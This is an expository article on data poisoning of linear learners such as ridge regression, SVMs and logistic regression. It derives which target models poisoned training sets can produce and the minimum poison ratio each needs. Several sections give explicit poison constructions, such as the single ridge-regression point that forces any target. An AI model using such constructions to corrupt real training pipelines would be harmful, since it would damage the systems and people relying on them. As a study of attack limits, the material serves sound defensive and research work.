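# Which Classifiers Data Poisoning Can Produce, and How to Decide It for a Given Learner

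## What it means for a poisoned training set to reach a target model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning system's training data by inserting or modifying samples. The first known case, from 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers wrote spam full of words common in ordinary mail, and filters trained on it blocked more legitimate email.

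An attacker may want to produce a particular filter with chosen parameters, not just a worse filter. Whether any set of poisoned examples can do this is a mathematical question, and for some learners it has an exact answer.

### Training a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of several classes. A simple spam filter turns an email into a list of numbers x, one count for each word in a vocabulary, and has a second list w with one weight per word. It multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results to get the linear score w·x. An email's label y is +1 if it is spam and −1 if it is legitimate, and the filter predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The weights are the classifier's parameters, and they determine its prediction for every email. The margin is the label times the score, and it is negative when the filter misclassifies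 the email.

Training chooses the parameters from examples whose labels are known. A loss function measures how badly given parameters fit one example. Logistic regression, a standard method for linear classifiers, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss is nearly zero for an email well on the correct side and grows the further the email falls on the wrong side. The learner returns the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training set. Many learners also add a regulariser, a penalty on large weights, so that a few odd examples cannot produce extreme parameters.

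The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. At a minimum of a smooth loss, every slope is zero. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the training examples' gradients. Each example therefore in effect pulls the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, and at the minimum these pulls balance.

### Adding poisoned points

The simplest attacker adds points to a clean data set and changes nothing else. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, adopt this assumption because altering or removing existing records typically takes administrative access. If the attacker adds ε poisoned points for every clean one, the poison ratio is ε, and the poisoned share of the whole training set is λ = ε/(1+ε). The two are nearly equal when ε is small, so a ratio of 0.03 is a share of about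 0.029. The difference grows with ε. A ratio of 1 is a share of one half, and a share of 1 means that the attacker has written all the data.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers a different kind of attacker, who can replace a limited number of training samples with arbitrary points. Replacement removes clean data as well as adding poison, so the clean data's influence on the model is no longer fixed. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the training data and the training procedure. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption suits a study of limits because anything a fully informed attacker cannot do is also impossible for a less informed one with the same powers. The attacker may still be restricted to a feasible set, the points that he or she is allowed or able to insert. For example, pixel intensities must lie between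 0 and 1.

Most poisoning attacks are designed to achieve an objective. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that contains a trigger pattern. Suya and colleagues contrast objective-driven attacks with model-targeted ones, in which the attacker first picks a specific parameter vector, the target model, and then looks for poison that makes training return it. (Targeted poisoning does not need a target model.) In a model-targeted attack, the objective matters only for the choice of target, so one method of building poison can serve many objectives.

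Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with directly overwriting a model's parameters. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, an existing attack with 3% poison changed the parameters by 2.45 times their original size, yet accuracy fell only from 92.35% to 89.56%. Overwriting the parameters with a change of only half their original size lowered accuracy to 69.80%. Perhaps the poisoning attack was badly optimised, or perhaps no poison in that quantity could have produced the more harmful parameters.

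Showing that poisoning cannot produce one target model does not rule out the attacker's broader objective. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants low accuracy succeeds by reaching any model with low accuracy. A defender would have to rule out all of them. An attacker can also benefit from aiming at a model without reaching it. In experiments by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, aiming at a very harmful model that the poison could not produce sometimes did more damage than exactly producing a milder one.

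### Senses of "attainable"

Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if some training set produces it. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, study the same situation as teaching, where a teacher who knows the learning algorithm chooses the whole training set to make the learner return a particular parameter vector. The attacker's task is harder when the training set also includes clean data that the attacker cannot change. A target is reachable at ratio ε if the attacker can make training return it by adding ε poisoned points per clean point. Every reachable target is attainable, because the clean and poisoned data together are a training set. An attainable target is unreachable at ratio ε when the clean data favor other models too strongly for the poisoned points to overcome.

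Reaching a target can also mean getting close to it. Suya and colleagues measure distance as the largest amount, over all possible inputs, by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's. The distance from one model to another need not equal the distance back. If it is small in both directions, the two models have almost the same loss everywhere, and so behave almost alike. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, Suya and colleagues show that a small distance also implies that the models' parameters are close.

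For classifiers, Liu and Zhu also distinguish between reaching the exact parameters and reaching only the decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the classifier's confidence but not its boundary. For example, if an email scores 0.5, logistic regression gives a 62% probability of spam. With all weights ten times larger, the score is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. An attacker who cares only about labels can therefore aim for whichever positive multiple of the weights is easiest to produce.

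An even looser criterion considers only the model's behaviour. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), the attacker accepts any parameters that give one chosen input the wrong label. An attack that meets the strict criterion also meets the looser ones, but proving that no attack can meet the strict one does not rule out the others. Even if no poison yields exactly w, some poison may still yield 2w, or a different model that makes the same mistakes.

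### The cancellation condition

Fix a target w. Let g_c be the average gradient of the clean data at w and g_p the average gradient of the poisoned data there. Clean points make up a share 1 − λ of the mixed training set and poisoned points a share λ, so the gradient of the average loss at w is (1 − λ)g_c + λg_p. If w is to be the minimum, the pulls must balance:

(1 − λ) g_c + λ g_p = 0.

This is the cancellation condition. A regulariser adds its own gradient at w to the sum.

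Koh and colleagues used the condition to simplify the attacker's task. Without a target, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, because every candidate set of poison leads to a different trained model. Once w is fixed, g_c is a constant that the attacker can compute without training a model. The attacker then only has to find poison whose average gradient equals −g_c/ε. At a ratio of 0.03, the average poison gradient must point in the opposite direction to the clean gradient and be about 33 times as long.

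Whether such poison exists depends on the gradients that the attacker's points can have. Let G be the set of all average gradients at w that allowed poison can produce. If one batch of poison has average gradient g₁ and another has g₂, then a blend of 30% of the first and 70% of the second has average gradient 0.3g₁ + 0.7g₂. G therefore contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members, which is what it means for a set to be convex. Lu and colleagues state the resulting test as a theorem: w is reachable at share λ if and only if zero lies in the convex set

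{(1 − λ) g_c + λ g : g in G}.

If some allowed poison satisfies the cancellation condition, its average gradient is a member of G that makes the sum zero, so zero is in the set. Conversely, if zero is in the set, some g in G makes the sum zero, and by the definition of G, some allowed poison has average gradient g.

In the theorem, "reachable" means that the gradient vanishes at w, which doesn't guarantee that training returns w. The theorem also treats data as a distribution, so poison points can appear in any proportions. An attacker with ten points can only set those proportions in tenths, and may narrowly miss a target that the theorem allows. Koh and colleagues face the same problem and allow "fractional copies" of points in their theorem.

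The set grows as λ grows. The reason is that Lu and colleagues count the clean data themselves as admissible poison, so an attacker with a larger budget can repeat the old attack and spend the surplus on copies of clean data. In symbols, suppose that a gradient g does the job at share λ, and take a larger share λ′. The blend

g′ = (1 − λ/λ′) g_c + (λ/λ′) g

lies in G, because g_c and g both do and G is convex. Substituting it gives (1 − λ′)g_c + λ′g′ = (1 − λ)g_c + λg, the same total as before. At λ = 0 the set is the single point g_c. At λ = 1 it is all of G, and if zero is missing even there, no amount of allowed poison will produce w. A target that lies between these extremes has a threshold τ, the poison ratio below which it is out of reach.

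### What convexity adds

A zero gradient marks a level spot, and a level spot need not be the lowest one. For a convex loss it is. The graph of a convex function never dips below its tangents, so for any other parameters v the average loss L satisfies

L(v) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(v − w).

If L is convex and the gradient ∇L(w) is zero, then L(v) ≥ L(w) for every v, so w is a global minimum. Logistic regression and support vector machines have losses that are convex in the parameters for every possible example. An average of convex functions is convex, so the average loss over the training set stays convex whatever poisoned examples are added.

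Several models may still tie for the lowest loss. If a word occurs in no training email, its weight has no effect on the loss, so changing that weight doesn't affect whether a model meets the cancellation condition. The learner may then return a different model from the one the attacker wanted. Liu and Zhu count teaching as successful only if the target is the unique minimum. Strict convexity guarantees that a minimum is unique, and adding a regulariser proportional to the squared length of w makes a convex loss strictly convex. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a kink at margin m = 1, where it has no single slope. Any slope between those on either side (a subgradient) can replace the gradient there, and the condition becomes that some choice of subgradients sums to zero.

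Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a vanishing gradient at w shows only that w is a stationary point, and training may end somewhere else. For example, the gradient of (w² − 1)² vanishes at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is a local maximum, where no sensible training procedure would settle. If the gradient does not vanish at w, then w still cannot be a minimum of a smooth loss. Lu and colleagues define reachability by a vanishing gradient even for these models, and remark that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* keeps their definition.

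Even for convex losses, the plain condition also assumes that the learner can choose any parameters. If the parameters must stay within a bounded set, the learner can stop at the edge of the set even though the loss keeps decreasing beyond it, and the condition no longer applies.

### A learner that returns the mean

A learner that takes a list of numbers and returns their mean fits the framework, because the mean w of numbers z minimises the average of ½(w − z)². This loss is strictly convex, and its gradient for one number is w − z. If 90 clean values average 0 and an attacker adds 10 values, each between −1 and 1, then ε = 1/9 and λ = 0.1.

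The clean gradient at w is w, however widely the clean values are spread. If the poisoned values average p, their gradient is w − p, and the cancellation condition is 0.9w + 0.1(w − p) = 0, or w = 0.1p. Since p can be anything from −1 to 1, the reachable means are exactly the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. Adding a regulariser of w²/8 to the loss changes the condition to 1.25w = 0.1p, which shrinks the interval to [−0.08, 0.08].

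Ten poisoned values cannot raise the mean to 0.2, but 23 can, since 23 ones among 113 numbers can raise it to 0.204. With 22, the highest possible mean is 0.196. No number of poisoned values can raise the mean to 1.5, because none of them can exceed 1. If the mean serves only as a cut-off for inputs that are always −0.5 or 0.5, matching the behaviour of a target mean of 0.3 requires no poison, because a cut-off at 0 sorts those inputs the same way.

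The interval also shows why the clean data had to count as admissible poison. If the attacker can insert only values between 0.5 and 1, a share of 0.1 gives means from 0.05 to 0.1, while a share of 0.5 gives means from 0.25 to 0.5. The target 0.1 is therefore reachable with the smaller share but not with the larger one.

If the poisoned values are unrestricted, an attacker can move the mean to any number. Ten copies of 50 move it to 5, and so does a single value of 455. Lu and colleagues find that an attacker with unrestricted points can likewise produce any target in least-squares regression, which fits a line or plane by minimising squared errors, at any poisoning ratio above zero. Statisticians had long known that one bad point can move such estimates arbitrarily far, a weakness called a breakdown point of zero. The newer result is stronger because it shows that the attacker can choose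 exactly where the estimate lands.

Such a question can be settled by a witness or by a certificate of unreachability. A witness is an explicit poisoned data set that produces the target. For a target of 0.07, ten copies of 0.7 are a witness, which anyone can check by computing the mean. A certificate proves that no allowed poison produces the target. A list of failed attempts can't prove this, because a better attack might exist. For a target of 0.2, the certificate is a bound on the gradient at w = 0.2. The clean data contribute 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and ten poisoned values between −1 and 1 contribute at least 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.08, so the total is at least 0.1 and cannot be zero. With many parameters, a single direction can serve as a certificate if every total gradient the attacker can produce has a positive component along it, because then none of those gradients is zero.

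## Linear models when the attacker writes the whole training set

An attacker who writes the whole training set has no clean data to overcome. If this attacker cannot produce a target, then no attacker can produce it at any poison ratio. Whether such targets exist depends on the learner.

Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a class. It minimises the squared error ½(w·x − y)², where the label y can be any number, plus a penalty on large weights. The support vector machine (SVM) combines the same penalty with the hinge loss, and regularised logistic regression combines it with the logistic loss. The penalty is a multiple of ½‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Its gradient is a multiple of w, so the penalty pulls the weights toward zero, more strongly the larger they are. For the learner to settle on w, the loss on the training data must pull equally hard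 in the opposite direction.

### The smallest training set for each target

Liu and Zhu measure the difficulty of a target by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of training points that make the learner return that target and no other. Earlier work on teaching mostly assumed a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the data. If the rule is a cut-off among the integers 1 to 10, two points can leave such a learner with only one rule. For example, a −1 at 8 and a +1 at 9 leave only the cut-off 9. If the cut-off can be any real number, any finite training set that fits one cut-off also fits an interval of others, so the teaching dimension is infinite. An SVM, however, puts the cut-off midway between the classes, so one point from each class, equally far from the desired cut-off, is enough.

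Liu and Zhu analyse learners that minimise the sum of the losses plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the regularisation weight, not the share of poison, which is 1 when the attacker writes everything. The simplest version has no bias term, a constant added to every score. The target is nonzero, since an empty training set already yields w = 0.

For logistic regression, a point with label y and margin m has gradient −yx/(1 + e^m) at w. The inner product of this gradient with w is −m/(1 + e^m), and that of the regulariser's gradient λw is λ‖w‖². If all the gradients sum to zero, so do these products, which gives

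Σ mᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) = λ‖w‖².

Each term on the left, t/(1 + e^t), is the outward pull of one point with margin t. Moving a point further along w increases the numerator, but the denominator grows too because the logistic loss flattens for points well on the correct side. The pull is largest where e^t(t − 1) = 1, at a margin of about 1.2785. There it equals exactly t − 1, or about 0.2785. This number is W(1/e), where the Lambert function W(z) is the solution u of ue^u = z. So n points pull outward by at most 0.2785n, and any training set that produces w has at least λ‖w‖²/0.2785 points.

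The same step works for the SVM. A point's outward pull equals its margin when the margin is below 1 and is zero when the margin is above 1, so the pull never exceeds 1. Liu and Zhu give explicit training sets that match both lower bounds. ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

| Learner | Points for exact parameters | With λ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 3 | Points for the boundary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | not applicable |
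| SVM | ⌈λ‖w‖²⌉ | 9 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉ | 33 | 1 |

In the worked example, the SVM's training set is nine copies of the point w/9, all labelled +1. Each copy has margin 1 and can supply a gradient of −w/9, so together they cancel the regulariser's gradient, w. Eight points are too few, because they can pull by at most 8 and the regulariser pulls by 9. For logistic regression, 33 copies of roughly 0.118w, each with a margin of about 1.06, cancel the regulariser's gradient. Here 32 points are too few, because they can pull by at most 8.91.

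Ridge regression needs only the input x = w with label 10. The target predicts 9 for this input. Liu and Zhu note in the journal version of their paper that the label deliberately overshoots this prediction to offset the regulariser.

An attacker who cares only about the decision boundary can scale down the target w before teaching it. In the example, dividing w by 3 reduces its length to 1, and the SVM then needs only one training point. For logistic regression, one point is enough only if the length is about 0.53 or less. The large counts in the table are therefore needed only to make the classifier confident.

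A bias term changes the counts slightly. The regulariser usually doesn't penalise the bias, so the effects of positive and negative points on it must cancel, and Liu and Zhu use equal numbers of each. Ridge regression then takes two points for any target with nonzero weights. Liu and Zhu's constructions for the other two learners may use one point more than the lower bound. The SVM in the example takes 10 points against a lower bound of 9, and logistic regression takes 34 against 33. They suspect that the gap is a technicality.

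None of these numbers depends on how many weights the model has, but some richer learners behave differently. A kernel learner scores an input by its similarity to the training points, and the Gaussian kernel measures similarity with a bell-shaped function of distance. *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) finds that regularised Gaussian-kernel learners have an infinite teaching dimension, although a teacher can still bring them close to a target.

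### One point against any amount of clean data

For ridge regression, a single point remains enough when the training set also contains clean data. Let r be the total gradient at w of everything except the poison, that is, the sum of the clean points' gradients plus λw. The attacker picks any nonzero number a and adds the point

x = a r, y = x·w + 1/a.

The target's error on this point, x·w − y, is −1/a. The gradient of the squared loss is the error times the input, (−1/a)(a r) = −r, which cancels r. The regularised loss is strictly convex, so w is its only minimiser and ridge regression returns it. If r is zero, the clean data already produce w. With no clean data, r is λw, and the formula reduces to Liu and Zhu's.

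Suppose 100 clean points all have x = 1 and y = 2, there is no regulariser, and the attacker wants the single weight to be −5. Then r = 100 × (−5 − 2) = −700. Choosing a = −0.01 gives the point x = 7, y = −135. Choosing a = 1 gives x = −700, y = 3501, where the label is within 1 of the target's prediction and only the input looks extreme. For a single point, the length of the input times the size of the error must equal ‖r‖, which grows with the clean data. If the feasible set bounds both, the attacker therefore again needs a minimum number of points. For example, if inputs cannot exceed 1 in size and errors cannot exceed 10, each point supplies at most 10 of the 700, so the attacker needs at least 70 points. Seventy copies of x = 1, y = −15 suffice.

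The construction shows why least squares has a breakdown point of zero. *Adaptive Capped Least Squares* (2021), following Hampel's 1971 work, defines the breakdown point as the smallest percentage of contaminated data that can drive an estimate to arbitrarily large values. For a sample of n points, *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives about one half for the median and 1/n for both the mean and least squares. The value 1/n is the lowest possible, and it tends to zero as n grows.

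*Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) describes the classical remedy, which is to replace the squared loss with one whose slope is bounded, such as the Huber loss. This limits the effect of an extreme label but not of an extreme input. A point's gradient is still the slope times x, so the attacker can offset a small slope with a longer x, and one point is again enough. Least trimmed squares, which fits only the points with the smallest errors, can have a breakdown point of about one half.

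To compute r, the attacker must know the clean data. Planting a backdoor in a linear classifier is a looser goal and requires much less knowledge. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show that an attacker can do it with high probability using one point, knowing only the size of the training set, a bound on the inputs and outputs, and the training procedure. They credit earlier work by Hoang with the exact one-point attack on linear and logistic regression. With labels of ±1, the logistic version cannot work for every target, because a single point's outward pull never exceeds 0.2785. Lengthening an input along w to strengthen its pull also raises its margin, which flattens the loss, and the attacker has only two labels to choose from. In linear regression the label can be any number, so the attacker can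 choose the error independently of the input.

### The ball of attainable models

With a summed loss, the attacker can overcome any regulariser by piling up points. This fails when the learner averages its losses, as in the definition of attainability by Suya and colleagues. They call w C_R-attainable if there is a training set D for which w minimises

(1/|D|) × (total loss on D) + C_R · R(w)

over the learner's parameter set, where R is the regulariser and C_R its weight. A thousand copies of a point now have exactly the same effect as one. In Liu and Zhu's terms, n points with regularisation weight λ correspond to C_R = λ/n, so fixing C_R means that λ grows along with the data.

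Combining this definition with Liu and Zhu's inner-product step gives the attainable models exactly. Take R(w) = ½‖w‖², let the learner choose any weights, and let c be the greatest outward pull of one point: 1 for the SVM and 0.2785 for logistic regression. If some training set produces w, its average gradient plus C_R w is zero. The inner product with w turns this into

average outward pull = C_R‖w‖².

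An average cannot exceed the largest value of its terms, so C_R‖w‖² ≤ c, and the length of w is at most √(c/C_R).

Conversely, every target within that length is attainable, and one training point is enough. For the SVM, take x = C_R w with label +1. Its margin is C_R‖w‖², which is at most 1, so the point can supply the gradient −C_R w and cancel the regulariser. For logistic regression with w ≠ 0, the pull t/(1 + e^t) rises continuously from 0 to 0.2785 as t goes from 0 to 1.2785, so some t in that range makes it equal C_R‖w‖². The point x = tw/‖w‖² with label +1 has margin t and gradient

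−x/(1 + e^t) = −C_R w.

In both cases the regulariser makes the minimum unique. The target w = 0 needs only an all-zero input.

The attainable models therefore form a ball around zero, with radius 1/√C_R for the SVM and √(0.2785/C_R) for logistic regression. At C_R = 0.01 the radii are 10 and about 5.3. Comparing the loss at w with the loss at zero weights gives looser bounds of 14.1 and 11.8, so the inner-product argument rules out many more targets. Ridge regression has no such limit, because training on the input x = w with label ‖w‖² + C_R produces any nonzero target w.

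Capping the length of the inputs rarely shrinks the ball, because the points that produce its members are short. For the SVM at C_R = 0.01, the longest of these points has length 0.1, so the whole ball stays attainable if the attacker may insert every point up to that length.

The ball also limits how confident a model can be, but not which labels it can assign. An SVM target with a weight vector of length 20 is unattainable at C_R = 0.01, but halving its weights gives an attainable model with the same decision boundary. The difference matters for an attack that aims at exact parameters. Suya and colleagues prove that their attack converges to any attainable target, but the proof does not cover targets outside the ball.

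The radius depends on the loss. The exponential loss e^(−m), used by AdaBoost, has a greatest outward pull of 1/e, or about 0.37, which gives a radius of about 6.1 at C_R = 0.01. The perceptron loss max(0, −m) is zero for every correctly classified point. Misclassified points and the regulariser both pull the weights inward, so w = 0 is the only attainable model. Lu and colleagues study a smoothed version of this loss and caution that it may not be sensible in practice.

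### Learners with a restricted parameter set

Suppose the learner chooses only among parameter vectors in a convex set, such as those of length at most B. No training set produces a target outside this set. From a target in its interior, small steps in every direction stay within the set, so the usual condition applies and the total gradient, including the regulariser's, must be zero.

A target on the boundary needs less, since the learner stays there if no permitted move lowers the loss. For a smooth convex loss L, the condition is

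∇L(w)·(v − w) ≥ 0 for every v in the parameter set.

The tangent inequality for convex functions then gives L(v) ≥ L(w) for every permitted v. Equivalently, the downhill direction −∇L(w) lies in the normal cone at w, the set of directions that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every permitted move. At an interior point the normal cone contains only zero, so the condition reduces to the usual ∇L(w) = 0.

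For the ball of radius B, the normal cone at a boundary point w consists of the vectors sw with s ≥ 0, which point straight outward. Liu and Zhu use this cone in a proof about SVMs with a bias term. Suppose an SVM has two weights, no regulariser and B = 2, and the target is (2, 0). The single point (0.1, 0) with label +1 gives the target a margin of only 0.2. The gradient there is (−0.1, 0), so the loss would fall further if the first weight could grow. The ball prevents this, so (2, 0) is the unique minimum within it. The attacker only needs the negative gradient at the target to point straight outward, and the gradient does not have to be zero.

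Weights at a corner of the allowed region are even easier for the attacker to produce. If each of two weights must lie between −1 and 1, the normal cone at (1, 1) contains every direction with no negative component, so many different total gradients keep the learner at that corner.

These weaker conditions do not enlarge the ball of attainable models if the parameter set contains zero. The learner can then shrink w toward zero, so the data must pull outward at least as hard as the regulariser pulls inward. The attainable models are those that lie in both the ball and the parameter set. If the parameter set excludes zero, models outside the ball can be attainable. For example, at C_R = 0.01 the ball has radius 10, but an SVM whose first weight must be at least 20 returns (20, 0) when its only training input is all zeros, because the constraint, rather than the data, stops the regulariser from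 shrinking that weight further.

### When the minimum is not unique or does not exist

Without a regulariser, a training set that is too small always leaves several models tied for the lowest loss, so the attacker cannot be sure which one the learner will return. Liu and Zhu prove that a target with d weights requires at least d training points. With fewer points, some direction is at right angles to every training input, so moving the weights along it does not change any training input's score. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, find that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, also requires a number of points proportional to d. A regulariser on all the weights removes such ties. Suya and colleagues also rely on a unique minimum when they analyse attainable models.

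If the regulariser ignores the bias term, several parameter settings can again tie for the minimum. For example, if every training label is +1, an SVM reaches its lowest possible loss with zero weights and any bias of 1 or more. Logistic regression has no minimum on the same data, because raising the bias always lowers the loss.

The same difference appears without a bias term. Suppose an unregularised learner has one weight and trains on the single input x = 1 with label +1. For the SVM, every weight from 1 upward has zero loss. For logistic regression, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the result depends on when training stops. With a regulariser of C_R = 0.01, each learner has a unique optimal weight, which is 1 for the SVM and about 3.36 for logistic regression.

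An attacker can also make unregularised logistic regression learn a finite target by including contradictory labels. When C_R is zero, the outward pulls must average zero, so a nonzero target must misclassify some of its training data unless every score is zero. One way to produce any nonzero target uses 4d points. The attacker chooses d linearly independent inputs that each score log 3 under the target, and includes each input three times with label +1 and once with label −1. The target gives each input a 75% probability of label +1, which matches its frequency in the data. The gradients therefore cancel at each input, and the minimum is unique because the inputs span all d dimensions.

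## Linear classifiers with clean data present: the minimum ratio of poison

One extreme point can outweigh any amount of clean data in ridge regression, but not in a linear classifier, where each point has only a limited pull toward larger weights. The clean data can pull much harder toward smaller weights, so some target classifiers can be produced only with a minimum ratio of poison to clean data. Lu and colleagues calculate that minimum exactly from a single number.

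### The clean push

Consider a nonzero target w and a learner with no regulariser. Let l′(m) be the slope of the loss at margin m. A point with input x and label y has gradient yx·l′(m), and the inner product of this gradient with w is m·l′(m). The clean push s is the average of m·l′(m) over the clean data. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so l′(m) is never positive. Each misclassified point adds a positive term to s, and each correctly classified point adds a negative or zero term. Computing s takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

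Suppose the target misclassifies all 100 clean points, each with margin −0.25. The hinge loss has slope −1 at that margin, so s = 0.25. The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^(−0.25)), or about −0.56, so s is about 0.14.

The clean push is also the rate at which the clean loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion. When s is positive, shrinking the weights would lower the clean loss, so the clean data pull the weights toward zero.

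### Why one number is enough

The cancellation condition requires the poison's average gradient to equal −g_c/ε, which is one equation for each weight. The attacker can easily satisfy most of these equations because a point's margin depends only on the part of its input that lies along w. Moving the input at right angles to w changes neither the margin nor the slope, but it can change the gradient in that direction by any amount, so only the part of the gradient along w is limited.

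That limit is c, the greatest outward pull of one point, which is 1 for the hinge loss and 0.2785 for the logistic loss. If s is positive, the attacker can reach w exactly when

ε ≥ s/c.

Taking the inner product of the cancellation condition with w shows why less poison fails. This gives (1 − λ)s − λp = 0, where p is the poison's average outward pull, so p = s/ε. Since p cannot exceed c, ε must be at least s/c.

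To see why this much poison is enough, choose a margin t at which one point's outward pull is exactly s/ε. Such a margin exists because the pull takes every value from 0 to c. Then put every poisoned point at

x = (t/s) g_c, with label +1.

Since w·g_c = s, the margin of this point is t. Its gradient is l′(t)(t/s)g_c, and since t·l′(t) = −s/ε, this equals −g_c/ε, as the condition requires. Lu and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They take any poison whose gradient cancels the clean gradient along w and move each point onto the line through g_c without changing its score.

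Their Theorem 2 covers every loss that depends on the input only through the score, and their Corollary 1 restates it for losses that depend only on the margin. Let a and b be the lowest and highest values of m·l′(m) that any allowed point can have, so that a = −c. For s ≠ 0, the target is reachable if and only if the poison share λ is at least the larger of

s/(s − a) and −s/(b − s).

If no point attains the relevant extreme value, λ must be strictly larger than the corresponding bound. As poison ratios, the two bounds are s/c and −s/b. When s is positive, only s/c matters.

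When s is negative, the clean data pull the weights outward, so the poison must pull them inward. A misclassified point can pull inward with unlimited force if its input can be arbitrarily long, so b is infinite and any positive ratio of poison is enough. With squared error, the pull is unlimited in both directions, so ridge regression has no threshold.

The theorem does not cover s = 0, but Lu and colleagues treat it separately. If g_c is zero, the clean data already produce w. Otherwise g_c is perpendicular to w, so a poisoned point along g_c has score zero. Under the logistic loss the slope at zero is −1/2, so copies of x = (2/ε)g_c with label +1 cancel the clean gradient at any positive ratio. So the threshold for both losses is τ = max(s, 0)/c.

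The construction assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily long in any direction and that poison can appear in any proportion. Restricting the attacker further can only raise the minimum, because the proof that less poison fails does not rely on these assumptions. Lu and colleagues extend their results to kernel learners by replacing x with a fixed list of features. The lower bound still holds for every kernel, but the construction also needs an input with exactly the right features. Such an input may not exist under the Gaussian kernel, because every feature vector has length 1.

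### Thresholds for common losses

For the hinge loss, the threshold is max(s, 0). For the logistic loss, it is max(s, 0)/0.2785, or about 3.6s when s is positive. A logistic target with s = 0.14 has a threshold of 0.50, so the attacker needs about one poisoned point for every two clean ones, which is a third of the training set. The table applies the formula to the target that gives each of 100 clean points a margin of −0.25.

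| Loss | Greatest outward pull c | Clean push s | Threshold τ | Poisoned points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 25 |
| Logistic | 0.2785 | 0.141 | 0.505 | 51 |
| Exponential | 0.368 | 0.321 | 0.873 | 88 |

These numbers are easy to check for a learner with one weight. Let the target weight be 1, and let all the clean points have x = −0.25 and label +1. Under the logistic loss, the clean points pull inward by 14.05 in total. Fifty poisoned points can pull outward by at most 13.92, which is too little. Fifty-one copies of x = 1.12 with label +1 pull outward by 14.05, which balances the clean points.

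With the hinge loss, 25 copies of x = 1 balance the clean data, so the total loss is flat between −4 and 1 and the learner may return any weight in that range. A 26th copy makes 1 the unique minimizer.

The logistic threshold in the table is only about twice the hinge threshold, rather than 1/0.2785 ≈ 3.6 times, because the same target has a smaller clean push under the logistic loss. For badly misclassified points the two pushes are nearly equal, so the thresholds differ by almost the full factor of 3.6. If every clean margin were −5, reaching the target would take at least 5 times as much poison as clean data under the hinge loss and nearly 18 times as much under the logistic loss.

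### Adding a regulariser

Lu and colleagues state their classifier thresholds without a regulariser, but the same steps work with one. Suppose the learner averages its losses over the whole training set and adds ½C‖w‖². The gradient of this penalty at w is Cw, and its inner product with w is r = C‖w‖². The cancellation condition along w becomes

(1 − λ)s − λp + r = 0.

Multiplying by 1 + ε gives εp = s + r + εr. Since p is at most c, the attacker needs ε(c − r) ≥ s + r. If s + r is positive, this means

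ε ≥ (s + r)/(c − r) when r < c,

and no ratio is enough when r ≥ c. For the logistic loss c is 0.2785.

This ratio is also sufficient. Let q = g_c + (1 + ε)Cw, the gradient the poison must now cancel, and let S = w·q = s + (1 + ε)r. The attacker picks a margin t at which one point's outward pull is S/ε, and puts all the poison at x = (t/S)q with label +1. Each point then has gradient −q/ε. The penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so training returns only w. If s + r is zero or negative, any positive ratio works.

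With s = 0.14 and no regulariser, the logistic threshold was 0.50. With r = 0.09, it rises to 0.23/0.1885, or 1.22, so the attacker needs more poisoned points than clean ones. Raising C further with the target fixed increases the threshold to 4.3 at r = 0.20 and about 48 at r = 0.27. The threshold becomes infinite at r = 0.2785, where the target is on the edge of the ball of attainable models, at ‖w‖ = √(0.2785/C).

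The one-weight example confirms the formula. With C = 0.09 and 100 clean points at x = −0.25, the threshold ratio of poisoned to clean points for a weight of 1 is 1.223. With 122 poisoned points, the total gradient at the target is at least 0.0003, so it cannot be zero. With 123 poisoned points all at margin 1.2785, the gradient would be −0.0006, and moving the points slightly off that margin brings it to zero.

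The regulariser raises the threshold so steeply because adding poison dilutes the clean data but not the penalty. If the learner sums its losses rather than averaging them, poison dilutes the penalty too. With r measured against the clean data alone, the threshold is then (s + r)/0.2785, which is finite for every r and equals 0.83 at r = 0.09.

### A threshold for parameters, not for a boundary

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number k leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the threshold. The clean push of kw is k times the inner product of w with the clean gradient at kw. As k falls to zero, that inner product stays bounded, so the clean push and the threshold both go to zero. Adding a regulariser does not prevent this, because the penalty term r shrinks even faster, in proportion to k².

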